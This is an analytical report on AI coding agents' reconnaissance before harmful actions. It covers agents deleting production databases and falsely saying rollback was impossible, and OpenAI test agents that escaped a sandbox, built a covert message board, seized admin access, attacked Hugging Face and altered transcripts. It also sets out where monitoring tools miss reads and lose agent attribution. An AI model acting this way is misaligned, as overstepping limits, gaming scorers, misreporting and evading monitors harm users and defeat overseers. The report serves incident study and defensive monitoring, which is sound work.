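The agent's explanation deserves the same caution as the one at PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking", but those words are not evidence of a state of mind. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his later post reporting that the rollback had worked.

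The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* treats the incident as overblown and suggests that Lemkin should have read the manual instead of believing the agent. Masad had confirmed that backups existed and that users could restore a project with one click. On that reading, the deletion was not strictly destructive, because Lemkin could undo it fairly easily. The agent still seriously overstepped its scope, and a user who trusted its account might have given up on recoverable data.

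The PocketOS agent also did not look closely at the volume it was about to delete, though it had searched widely enough to find a token in an unrelated file. It told Crane that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and that it had not read how Railway's volumes work across environments.

Newer models have made similar mistakes. Antipov (2026) reported on 30 July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only part of the data. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files the same summer. OpenAI said the model had tried to change the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory to point to a temporary folder, but had then mistakenly deleted the home directory itself. Printing the location before deleting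 anything would have exposed the error.

### Checking a target and searching for authority

An agent can accidentally delete the wrong thing only if it is able to delete it and is mistaken about what the thing is or whether the user wants it gone. Checking the target makes a mistake less likely. Finding a new access key doesn't correct a mistake, and it increases the number of things the agent could destroy by mistake.

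Suppose an agent makes 200 deletions and has the wrong target in 5% of them. If its key works only in staging, the ten mistakes destroy some test data, but if the key also works in production, any of them may delete customers' records. If the agent checks every target first and catches four mistakes in five, only two remain with either key. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it makes little sense to combine both kinds of search in a single measure of reconnaissance.

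| What the agent looks for | An example | Likely effect on the risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Which environment a setting points to | Printing the database's address before changing its structure | Lowers it |
| What else depends on a resource | Checking whether production uses the same volume | Lowers it |
| Whether a separate backup exists | Listing the backups and their locations | Lowers it, though an attacker might run the same search |
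| The key that a failing program normally uses | Reading that program's configuration | Changes it little, if the agent uses the key only for that program |
| Any key that works | Searching unrelated projects for tokens | Raises it |
| An administrator's password | Reading maintenance scripts after a refusal | Raises it |

A more careful agent at PocketOS would have left more reconnaissance in the log. It would have read Railway's documentation, listed the volumes and checked which environments used them, and it might then have asked Crane what to do. A monitor that scored sessions by the number of reads would have rated that session more suspicious than the one that destroyed the database, where the search that led to the harm may have been a single command.

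It is harder to tell from a log what an agent was searching for than the table suggests. The PocketOS agent had a reason to look at credentials because it had run into a credential mismatch. A text search for "token" could have returned both the key the staging system was supposed to use and the one from the unrelated file. The log would show which key the agent chose only when the agent used it. A monitor could then compare where the key came from with what the task needs, but the next request may already be the deletion. This is one reason to require confirmation before deletion as well as watching for searches.

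Checking also helps only if the agent responds sensibly to what it finds. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.3-Codex*, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the session. An agent in this position has inspected the files and correctly noticed a change. If it mistakes the change for an error and restores the earlier version, it can erase work that exists nowhere else.

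### What developers measure

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex against this behaviour. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. OpenAI also added instructions to its coding program telling the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. To check whether the training worked, OpenAI developed a new test of destructive actions.

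OwnYourAI reproduces the scores, where higher is better. The original GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, the next three versions scored 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. If the score is the share of test cases in which the model avoided destroying anything, the failure rate halved in one release, from 24% to 12%. This is good evidence that training can reduce the problem, at least in situations that resemble the training. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still had a section on accidental data-destructive actions.

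A different measure worsened that summer. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 that Sol's rate of destructive behaviour in an internal simulation was 0.019%, about six times GPT-5.5's 0.003%, although both rates are tiny. According to the card, Sol tended to assume that it could do anything the user had not clearly prohibited. An agent with that tendency might well use a key it came across, because few users think to forbid it.

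The 12% and 0.019% figures are compatible. A test of destructive actions presumably puts the model in situations where it might destroy something, while OpenAI intended its simulation to resemble normal deployment, where most tasks give a model little occasion to do so. The two figures also come from different models. The test therefore does not show that agents destroy data in one session out of eight, nor is the simulation reassuring about an agent with access to a production database.

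The available statements about Anthropic's models are mostly comparisons without rates. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic calls an action "reckless" when the model ignores an explicit or common-sense safety constraint. Anthropic describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* says that its later model Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Antipov's report of the destroyed database came six days later. The two are compatible, since a behaviour that is rare in testing can still appear within days once many people use a model.

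None of these figures shows what the agent looked at before it acted. A model that checked a target and stopped gets the same credit in an overall score as one that never considered deleting it. Anyone who wants to use reconnaissance as a precursor needs to know how often agents act destructively in sessions where they search for new authority and in sessions where they don't. A developer that keeps full records of its simulations could probably calculate both rates.

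### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

The real incidents became known because they made good stories. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* are later examples, and both describe spectacular alleged losses. Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI. People rarely publish accounts of an agent that found a token and left it alone, and a company that restores a database from the previous night's backup has little reason to mention it.

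This selection matters most when estimating how often a search for keys leads to damage. A collection of destructive sessions can give a rough idea of how often such a search came before the damage, but it leaves out the sessions in which an agent searched for keys and nothing happened. Suppose ten agents deleted databases last year and all ten had searched for keys first. The search would be an excellent warning if only twenty agents searched for keys that year and nearly worthless if ten million did, but the ten news stories would be the same in both cases.

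Incident registers do not solve this problem. The OECD's entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is AI-generated text based on news coverage, and it concerns a prototype that had harmed nobody. Counting entries would therefore measure press attention as much as damage.

The simulation figures suggest how many cases of destructive behaviour the news could be missing. If OpenAI's rates are shares of sessions, a million sessions would include about 30 with destructive behaviour at GPT-5.5's rate and about 190 at Sol's. A handful of published disasters is compatible with either number, since many of these sessions might involve only small losses, such as an overwritten edit, that the user notices and repairs.

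The cases are also too few and too loosely described to rank the routes. PocketOS could count as an obstacle case or a case of too little inspection, depending on whether the search for the token or the unchecked volume was decisive. Amazon's planted instruction never ran, and Irregular's agents and the New York prototype operated in test environments. Most accounts of real losses were written after the damage by people who already knew which step had mattered. But at OpenAI, an alert about scanning came before an outage, so people had a chance to act on the searching before they knew how it would end.

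## A scan alert at OpenAI before an outage and an intrusion

On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines on a network to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to agents taking a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and two weeks later agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Before the outage, the responders had also found agents exchanging messages and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. That was a good reason to stop the run, although the port sweep alone was weak evidence in a hacking test. Stopping the run would probably have prevented the outage, though perhaps not the intrusion.

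### Agents probe a shared package service

The service was Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran its own copy so that agents could install packages without direct internet access. The agents worked in separate containers, which are isolated computing environments, but many shared one Artifactory login and could leave files on the service.

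During training, agents were assigned some tasks that they could not complete as given. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet that relied on Google Drive files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but the attempt left a file there. On 12 May an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note on Artifactory on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed some disallowed internet access and an agent using the board.

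As at PocketOS and in Irregular's tests, agents that met an obstacle searched for a way around it. Unlike in those cases, one agent's discoveries stayed on the board for other agents to use.

The agents in the June incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it without some of its usual safeguards to measure the most a model can do. On the evening of 26 June, agents used another flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared login into administrator access. They created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes, and at 23:01 UTC they downloaded a type of plugin that can run commands on the server.

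### From the alert to the outage

The port-sweep alert came the next day, when the administrator accounts already existed. In NIST's older terms, the alert was an indicator of one incident and a precursor of another. The responders linked the activity to ExploitGym. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue.

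OpenAI can confirm that agents ran a plugin as early as 29 June. They kept sharing commands, results and credentials through the board until their sustained, heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI doesn't establish that the agents behind the sweep were the ones that overloaded Artifactory.

The outage was a side effect. OpenAI describes no attempt to delete Artifactory's contents or shut it down, and the agents had little reason to disable a service they relied on for packages and messages. No single step disabled it, and OpenAI could restore it in about a day, with a rebuilt copy running early on 6 July, so the outage doesn't fit this report's definition of a destructive action. A monitor watching for deletions would have detected nothing, even though the agents were far outside their scope.

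After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised Artifactory user and the plugins, and concluded that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt service blocked the flawed route, and new research workloads no longer received the shared login. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

### What the responders could have known on 27 June

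Scanning looks normal in a hacking test. An ExploitGym agent has to attack a program running in another container, so it may well need to find out what responds on the network. The test was also supposed to be isolated, so it was reasonable to think that any misbehaviour would stay inside it.

OpenAI gives no count of similar alerts, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this one was. The company started tens of thousands of agents in one batch in July. If a June batch were that large and one agent in a thousand set off a port-sweep alert, responders would face dozens of such alerts.

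But the responders had more to go on than the sweep, because their investigation had also found the message board and the route through Artifactory. The hacking test explained why agents would be attacking something, but their assignment was to break into a particular program other than Artifactory. So on 27 June, why the agents were using the package service in this way mattered more than whether scanning was normal for a hacking test.

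| Fact | When it existed | Who knew, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | By 27 June | The responders |
| Agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory | By 26 May | An internal team had seen some disallowed internet access; OpenAI doesn't mention whether the on-call staff knew |
| Artifactory had two unauthorised administrator accounts | From the evening of 26 June | Responders found an unauthorised user on 5 July |
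| Agents had put a plugin on the server | From 23:01 UTC on 26 June | Responders found plugins on 5 July |
| Many of the test's tasks might be impossible | Before the run | OpenAI examined this in its later investigation |
| Artifactory had other flaws that opened a way out | Before the run | OpenAI calls them previously unknown |

The third row was probably the easiest to check. Someone with access to Artifactory could have listed its administrators, seen two accounts that no employee had created, and known this was a break-in. OpenAI doesn't say which checks the responders made on 27 June. Its comment that they found signs of compromise "this time" on 5 July suggests that they had found none earlier.

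The May observations would have mattered just as much. If agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory, nobody could assume that the test was isolated, which was the best argument for letting the run continue. Teams seem to have shared information poorly. OpenAI writes that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board.

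OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. It also reviewed the training of the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common over part of one training run. In one example, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to change the time, for which it was rewarded. A responder looking at a port sweep in June could not have known that training had encouraged this kind of search.

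OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight is fair for the later flaws and the effects of training, but less convincing for the message board and the route through the network, since the responders had found both.

The company also claims that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI revised the system after learning what to look for and doesn't report its false alarm rate. OpenAI's new rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes comes closer to addressing the problem on 27 June, which was not a missing alert.

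### Whether stopping the run would have prevented the intrusion

Artifactory became overloaded during the week after the alert, so ending the run on 27 June would probably have kept it working. The effect on the later intrusion is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations two days after responders had proof of a compromise and took the service down on 5 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

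The agents soon had a new message board too, where they wrote their messages in folder names. OpenAI notes that the research model had been training while the earlier board and internet access were available. Replacing a server could not undo anything the model had learned from them. A stop in June would therefore have helped most if it had led OpenAI to ask why agents kept trying to get out.

OpenAI reacted differently to an alert on 19 July. At 12:03 UTC the same kind of monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by accounts associated with Artifactory, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a server. The alert concerned accounts using their authority, which is harder to explain as ordinary exploration than a port sweep is. But the responders had also been through the July outage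 by then, which may have made them quicker to act on any alert.

When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. From this, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

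### Hugging Face's record of the intrusion

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and then run commands. By 12 July, they had administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and on 13 July they downloaded private source code.

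Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 actions that the company reconstructed, grouped into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The phases fall into two stages. In the first, agents got out of OpenAI's environment and took over a computing environment hosted by another company. In the second, they used that hosted environment to attack Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily figures that add up to the same total. The shares in the table are calculated from these daily figures.

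| Day | Actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21.5% | Escaping the test and setting up a channel for commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6.4% | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 43.6% | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22.1% | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6.4% | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

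The day classed as reconnaissance was one of the two quietest. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the activity consisted of searches of code search engines and Hugging Face's own public interface for identifiers of the infrastructure under attack. A volume-based alarm would have been more likely to go off on 9 July than on 10 July, the day before the breach.

The agents also did a good deal of searching on days the label doesn't cover. noze reports that their first command in the third-party environment, on 9 July, checked which account they had and which storage was attached. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents examined the permissions of Hugging Face's server-management system on 11 July and mapped its production databases on 12 July. They were already inside by then. Reconnaissance continued throughout the intrusion because each new level of access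 gave the agents more to look at.

The counts are also incomplete. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's explanation that it recovered logs from the third-party environment and matched them with its own. The total covers only the actions the company could recover, and may not include activity on OpenAI's message board. The low count for 10 July may partly reflect where the records came from.

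Most of the actions led nowhere, and Hugging Face writes that the failed attempts hid the path that worked. Its security products produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that the company failed to connect them or give them high enough priority. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. At OpenAI, responders had already connected the sweep to the message board but let the run continue. Connecting weak signals better might therefore have helped Hugging Face more than it would have helped OpenAI's staff on 27 June.

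The agents caused less destruction than their access allowed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A dry run of a deletion can show whether the deletion would work, so it is also reconnaissance. An observer who saw only the names of the calls might have counted them as attempted destruction.

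### Why the agents attacked

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' motives. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the July board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

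Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Each agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into its target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Agents then searched for Hugging Face credentials, hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

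OpenAI gives a slightly different explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions online. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets of challenge solutions, which could have served either aim. Wijk and colleagues have stronger evidence because they read the agents' reasoning, and they conclude that understanding the scorer seems to have mattered more than stealing answers.

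Most of the attackers did not start out planning to attack Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined quickly, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They expected the research to be useful to the group and tended to help other agents. Some also experimented with deliberately disabling their own target programs, to test whether Artifactory would replace them with easier versions.

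Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to these findings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and some of the records contained falsified commands. They also did not assess OpenAI's own investigation process.

The most important limit of the two investigations, for the alert of 27 June, is the period they covered. Their agreed dates began on 26 June, but almost all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later. Impossible tasks may well have driven the June agents too, since OpenAI had run the same test. Neither investigation explains what the agents that scanned the ports were looking for.

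## What the logs record and what they miss

An investigator usually has to combine several logs to find out what an agent looked at before something went wrong. The agent's transcript contains its commands and often its reasoning, but not what happened inside a script it ran. The operating system can record which files the script opened, but not why. A cloud provider's log may show a request without showing that an agent made it. Reads, which make up most reconnaissance, are especially easy to miss because several common monitoring tools record only changes by default.

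### One action in four logs

Suppose a developer asks an agent why last night's backup report is empty. The agent runs `python3 scripts/check_backups.py`, a helper script already in the project. The script opens `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds the developer's keys to Amazon's cloud, and uses one of them to request a list of storage containers. It then prints "0 backups found" and stops.

The agent program writes the transcript. It may also have hooks, which are points where it runs another program chosen by the user or the company and passes it details of the current step. The operating system can record processes and files, the cloud service keeps an audit log of requests, and a database can log queries.

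| Log | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The developer's question, the command, the printed line and perhaps the model's reasoning | The credentials file and the cloud request |
| Hook | The command, time, machine, user and session | The file and the request, because the script handled them without using the agent's tools |
| Operating-system records | Python starting, opening the credentials file and connecting to Amazon | The developer's question and the content of the encrypted request |
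| Cloud audit log | A request to list storage, made with the developer's key | The script, and often the fact that an agent ran it |

If the script had deleted the containers and printed the same line, only the cloud log would look different. An investigator could also tell by reading the script, provided nobody had changed it since it ran.

### What AgentSpy records beneath a command

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records what happens inside such scripts. The tool runs the agent in a disposable virtual machine and logs system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it starts another program, opens a file or connects to a network address. Linux's audit system records these calls for the agent and every process it starts, and a network monitor matches the addresses to host names. To keep the log manageable, AgentSpy records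 that a program opened a file but not each later read from it. It then summarizes the run as the commands, files and hosts involved, with a count for each.

In one test, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. One step in its transcript contained a short piece of code, which the system calls showed connecting 35 times to Crossref, a registry of publications, to look up seven titles. The researchers also constructed an attack in which a script named `sync_cache.sh` uploads the user's private keys for logging in to other computers, then performs the check the user expects. The transcript records one successful command, while the system calls show a program opening a private key and connecting to an unfamiliar host.

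Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task resembled each other more than sets that included another task's runs, so such records could help establish what is normal for a task. Two of the researchers then inspected the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests, and found activity unrelated to the task in 16. In five of these the agent had explored its surroundings, such as the directories around its workspace, and in six it had read the files used to grade it. Sixteen may be an overcount, because in one flagged run the agent had searched the web for suspicious titles from the bibliography, which seems closely related to its task of checking references.

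The team also ran five tasks with and without an instruction to run a harmful script. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and fixed rules applied to its system calls caught 14 of those attacks. In the other four, the script added an attacker's address to the project's version control settings so that a later upload could go there. The rules missed this because they permitted changes inside the project and nothing had left the machine yet. None of the 32 runs without an attack raised an alert, but with so few runs, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

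Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from monitoring in 12 comparisons, each of ten runs with monitoring and ten without. In eight of the comparisons, the median time was shorter with monitoring. Monitoring cannot speed up a run, so these differences came from the large variation in running times. With that much variation, the comparisons could have detected only a large effect.

### Elastic's records of Cursor agents

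Few companies will run every developer's agent in a disposable virtual machine. Elastic, which makes search and security software, collects records from agents on its employees' computers. Its *13 million tool calls* explains that hooks in Cursor run a 280-line script whenever a session begins or ends, or the agent runs a command, reads or edits a file, calls an external tool or starts another agent. The script logs the time, user, machine, model, session and command or file path on one line, and Elastic's security software copies that line to a central database.

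Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in the first two months after the May 2026 rollout. The agents probably took fewer than 13 million actions, because a single shell command can trigger one hook before it runs, another afterwards, and a third that fires for any successful tool call.

Elastic could have used some of these hooks to block actions. Before running a command or reading a file, Cursor waits for the script to return "allow", "deny" or "ask". Elastic's script always returns "allow", so it would approve both the search for a key and the deletion that used it. It does so before writing to the log, so a logging fault loses a log entry but does not delay the developer. Elastic wanted to see what agents did without disrupting anyone's work, and expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down. It may add targeted controls later.

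File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one on Elastic's machines, but in *TraceLab*'s Claude Code sessions, shell calls outnumbered uses of the reading tool. Part of the difference may come from how the agents open files. When an agent uses a reading tool, the file's path is logged in a separate field, but when it runs `cat config/.env`, the path is logged as part of the command text. Elastic's sample query for credential files checks only the path field, so it would miss the `cat` command.

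Hooks can also fail without anyone noticing. Cursor did not run the script if its path contained a space, and it loaded new hooks only after a restart, so Elastic's deployment system reported success while no records arrived. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks. Elastic suggests looking for machines that are still active but have stopped sending events.

### Session files as evidence

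The agent program usually saves a transcript without any setup. *Lab Notes*, a blog post for forensic investigators, describes the session files that Claude Code stores in the user's home directory. They contain the time, tool, exact command, full output and working directory for each step. In the post's lab test, one simple request led to 97 commands, which an investigator could read in order. The files fully record the agent's tool calls, but the AgentSpy tests show that they do not fully record what the resulting programs do, although the post calls them a full record of every action the agent took.

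Only ordinary file permissions protect these files. An intruder who controls the developer's account can edit or delete them, and so can the agent, which runs under the same account. Claude reportedly deleted most of benvanik's January logs. *Lab Notes* recommends sending copies to a protected location and raising an alert when someone deletes or changes the log directories in bulk. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the OpenAI incident and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them, so investigators need at least one record that the agent could not write to.

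Session files are also useful to attackers. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogued what four agent programs, including Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, leave on a computer. Their session files can contain internal host names, deployment procedures and commands with passwords in them. An intruder could learn about a company's systems from these files with much less searching of the network. Keeping a central copy protects the evidence from deletion, but it also creates another place where someone could steal those secrets.

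Intact logs can help show why an agent searched. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose session records often let an investigator follow a user's message through the model's reasoning to a tool call. The paper classifies each action as directly requested by the user, inferred by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or of unclear origin. An investigator would interpret a search for an administrator's password very differently if the user had asked for it.

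### Separating the agent from the person

An operating-system log that contains only a user name cannot show whether the developer or the agent ran a command, because both use the same account. Investigators therefore look at process lineage, the chain of programs that started one another. In the backup example, Cursor started a shell, which started Python. If the developer had typed the command, a terminal program would more likely have started the shell. Sophos used a chain like this to trace a PowerShell command back to the browser add-on for Claude Code.

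Even a complete chain may not show whether the agent or the developer ran a command, because the developer can also type in Cursor's terminal. Similarly, Weis, Welter and Apel write that existing telemetry cannot distinguish an agent's code changes from automatic completions and human edits.

The chain can also break when a program outlives the one that started it, because Linux then gives it a new parent, often the service manager `systemd`. The same can happen when an agent sets up a program for the operating system to start later. Elastic investigated a case from July 2026 in which shells started by Claude Code opened tunnels from the internet to a program on a Mac laptop. The session also installed background services to keep the tunnels open. One tunnel program first appeared under a shell and later under `launchd`, which starts background services on macOS. An analyst who saw only the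 later event would have had no sign of an agent. Elastic had several days of telemetry, including the earlier events, and still could not determine whether someone was managing a private dashboard or doing something worse.

The link to the agent also breaks when its script writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks this by having the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, mark the agent. The mark spreads to any program the agent starts, any file a marked program writes, and any program that reads a marked file. When a marked program exits, the program that started it is marked too.

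In the test, a script wrote and renamed a temporary file, and a separate monitoring script then read it. Agent-Warden connected the two in all 120 runs. Langfuse, which records what an agent application reports about itself, did not. A separate stress test ran 0.2% to 3.5% slower with Agent-Warden switched on.

The marks would probably spread quickly on a developer's computer. If the developer opened a file written by the agent, the text editor would receive the mark and pass it to every file it saved afterwards. A mark therefore shows that the agent may have influenced a file or program, not that the agent was responsible. Cui and colleagues chose to risk too many links rather than miss some, but they did not measure how many false links everyday work would produce. Agent-Warden also loses its marks on files when the computer restarts, and does not yet follow data that programs exchange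 over network connections.

Process lineage doesn't extend beyond a single machine. A cloud service identifies the caller only by the key or login sent with a request, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. The paper recommends credentials that name both the person and the agent. Some services already record the difference. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), GitHub's audit log has one field that marks an event as an agent's and another that identifies the agent's session.

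*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Delegation makes tracing harder because an agent that passes work to another may shorten or drop the user's original instruction. The final request can then have a valid identity attached but nothing linking it to the task the user approved.

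### Missing reads, hidden reasoning and old records

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is a rule meant to detect AI programs opening credential files. According to its description, on Linux it receives events only when a program creates a file, not when one opens an existing file. The version of 25 September 2026 lists the same limitation. On a Linux machine the rule would therefore miss the backup script opening `~/.aws/credentials`. It would probably miss this even with the missing events, because it looks for program names such as `claude` and `codex`, and `python3` opened the file.

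Linux itself can record such events, as AgentSpy shows. Elastic's *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* uses the same audit system to watch selected files, but it excludes users' home directories, where the credentials file in the example is stored.

Other systems also need extra setup. According to Kramer, the standard file events on a Mac show changes but do not confirm reads. More detailed records, which link events to processes, require a specially signed monitoring program with access to the whole disk. Windows can log reads if an administrator turns on file auditing and selects the files to watch. On Linux, logging file access broadly can produce a very large number of records, many from ordinary programs.

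Even a complete list of what an agent read would leave its purpose uncertain. The purpose may appear only in the agent's reasoning, but Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers encrypt the reasoning they return. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators cannot in general reconstruct this reasoning faithfully from the other data a system saves. Rerunning the session may not help either, because a model can make a different choice given the same input.

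Records also expire. *Where Accountability Lives* reports that GitHub keeps the Git events in its audit log for seven days. Elastic's script deletes its local logs after 30 days, though the central copies remain. At OpenAI, 50 days passed between the first file an agent left on Artifactory and the port-sweep alert. An investigator with only 30 days of logs would have missed the agents' first notes to one another and their first route to the internet.

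Keeping more log data for longer reduces users' privacy, because an agent's log is also a detailed record of how its user works. Elastic says it collects no file contents, prompts or model responses, and it limits access to the team that runs the system. It explained this to employees before the rollout and reports no objections to the basic idea. Without the prompt, though, an investigator may be unable to judge whether a search was within scope.

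Logs that leave out prompts can still contain sensitive material. On the Mac that Elastic investigated, the recorded commands included a user name and password. Elastic's Cursor logs also keep the original message from each hook, including any new fields that Cursor adds, so Elastic would need to check after each Cursor update that those fields contain no private text.

### The minimum record of a session

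*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields to log whenever one agent delegates work to another, including the time, the overall workflow, the step that made the request, both agents' identities, the permissions used and the outcome. Reconstructing a session that also includes ordinary commands requires a few more fields.

| Field | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Time, from synchronised clocks | Put events from different logs in order |
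| Session, step and parent step | Join the steps of one session and follow delegated work |
| The user's instruction, or a protected reference to it | Judge whether a search was within scope |
| Separate identities for the person and the agent | Distinguish their actions under a shared account |
| Machine, process number and parent process | Connect a command to the programs it started |
| Exact command or request, and each file, host or cloud resource it reached | See what the agent looked for and what it opened |
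| An identifier for the key or role used, but not the key itself | Notice when the agent switches to different permissions |
| Outcome, including refusals | See whether a search began after the agent met an obstacle |

No single log in the backup example contains all of these. Elastic's hook records come fairly close, but its script does not extract a process number or an identifier for the key. To match a hook record with an operating-system record, an investigator would have to compare the machine, the time and the text of the command. That should work well enough for `python3 scripts/check_backups.py`, but would be much harder for an `ls` that several agents ran on the same machine in the same second.

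## Rules and measures that pick out reconnaissance

A security rule can fire on a single event, such as a coding agent opening a file of cloud keys. A monitor can also add up many accesses over part of a session. Single-event rules are easy to understand, but they match some ordinary work and miss any search that uses an unlisted program or file name. How useful a running total is depends on what it counts. In two invented sessions, counting directories makes a careful agent look more suspicious than one that deletes a storage volume, while counting credential searches soon after a refusal ranks the two correctly. Experiments on people found that intruders could be detected because they searched widely. But those experiments assumed that an account's owner knows where things are, and an agent usually doesn't.

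### Rules that fire on one event

Elastic's rule for AI programs that access sensitive files fires when one event meets three conditions:

1. A program successfully opened, created or modified a file.
2. The program's name is on a list of AI tools, which includes `claude`, `cursor`, `codex` and `copilot`.
3. The file's name is on a list of sensitive files. Many of these hold browser passwords, cookies or cloud keys. Others are start-up files such as `.bashrc`, which an attacker might edit so that malicious code runs again whenever the user opens a shell.

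Elastic gives the rule high severity and a risk score of 73 out of 100, but its investigation guide says only that such access is unusual and "warrants investigation". The guide suggests checking whether the company has authorised the tool, whether the same machine raised other alerts, and whether the tool accessed several sensitive directories in a row. It names two sources of false positives, security scanners that use AI and development work in which an AI tool analyses code.

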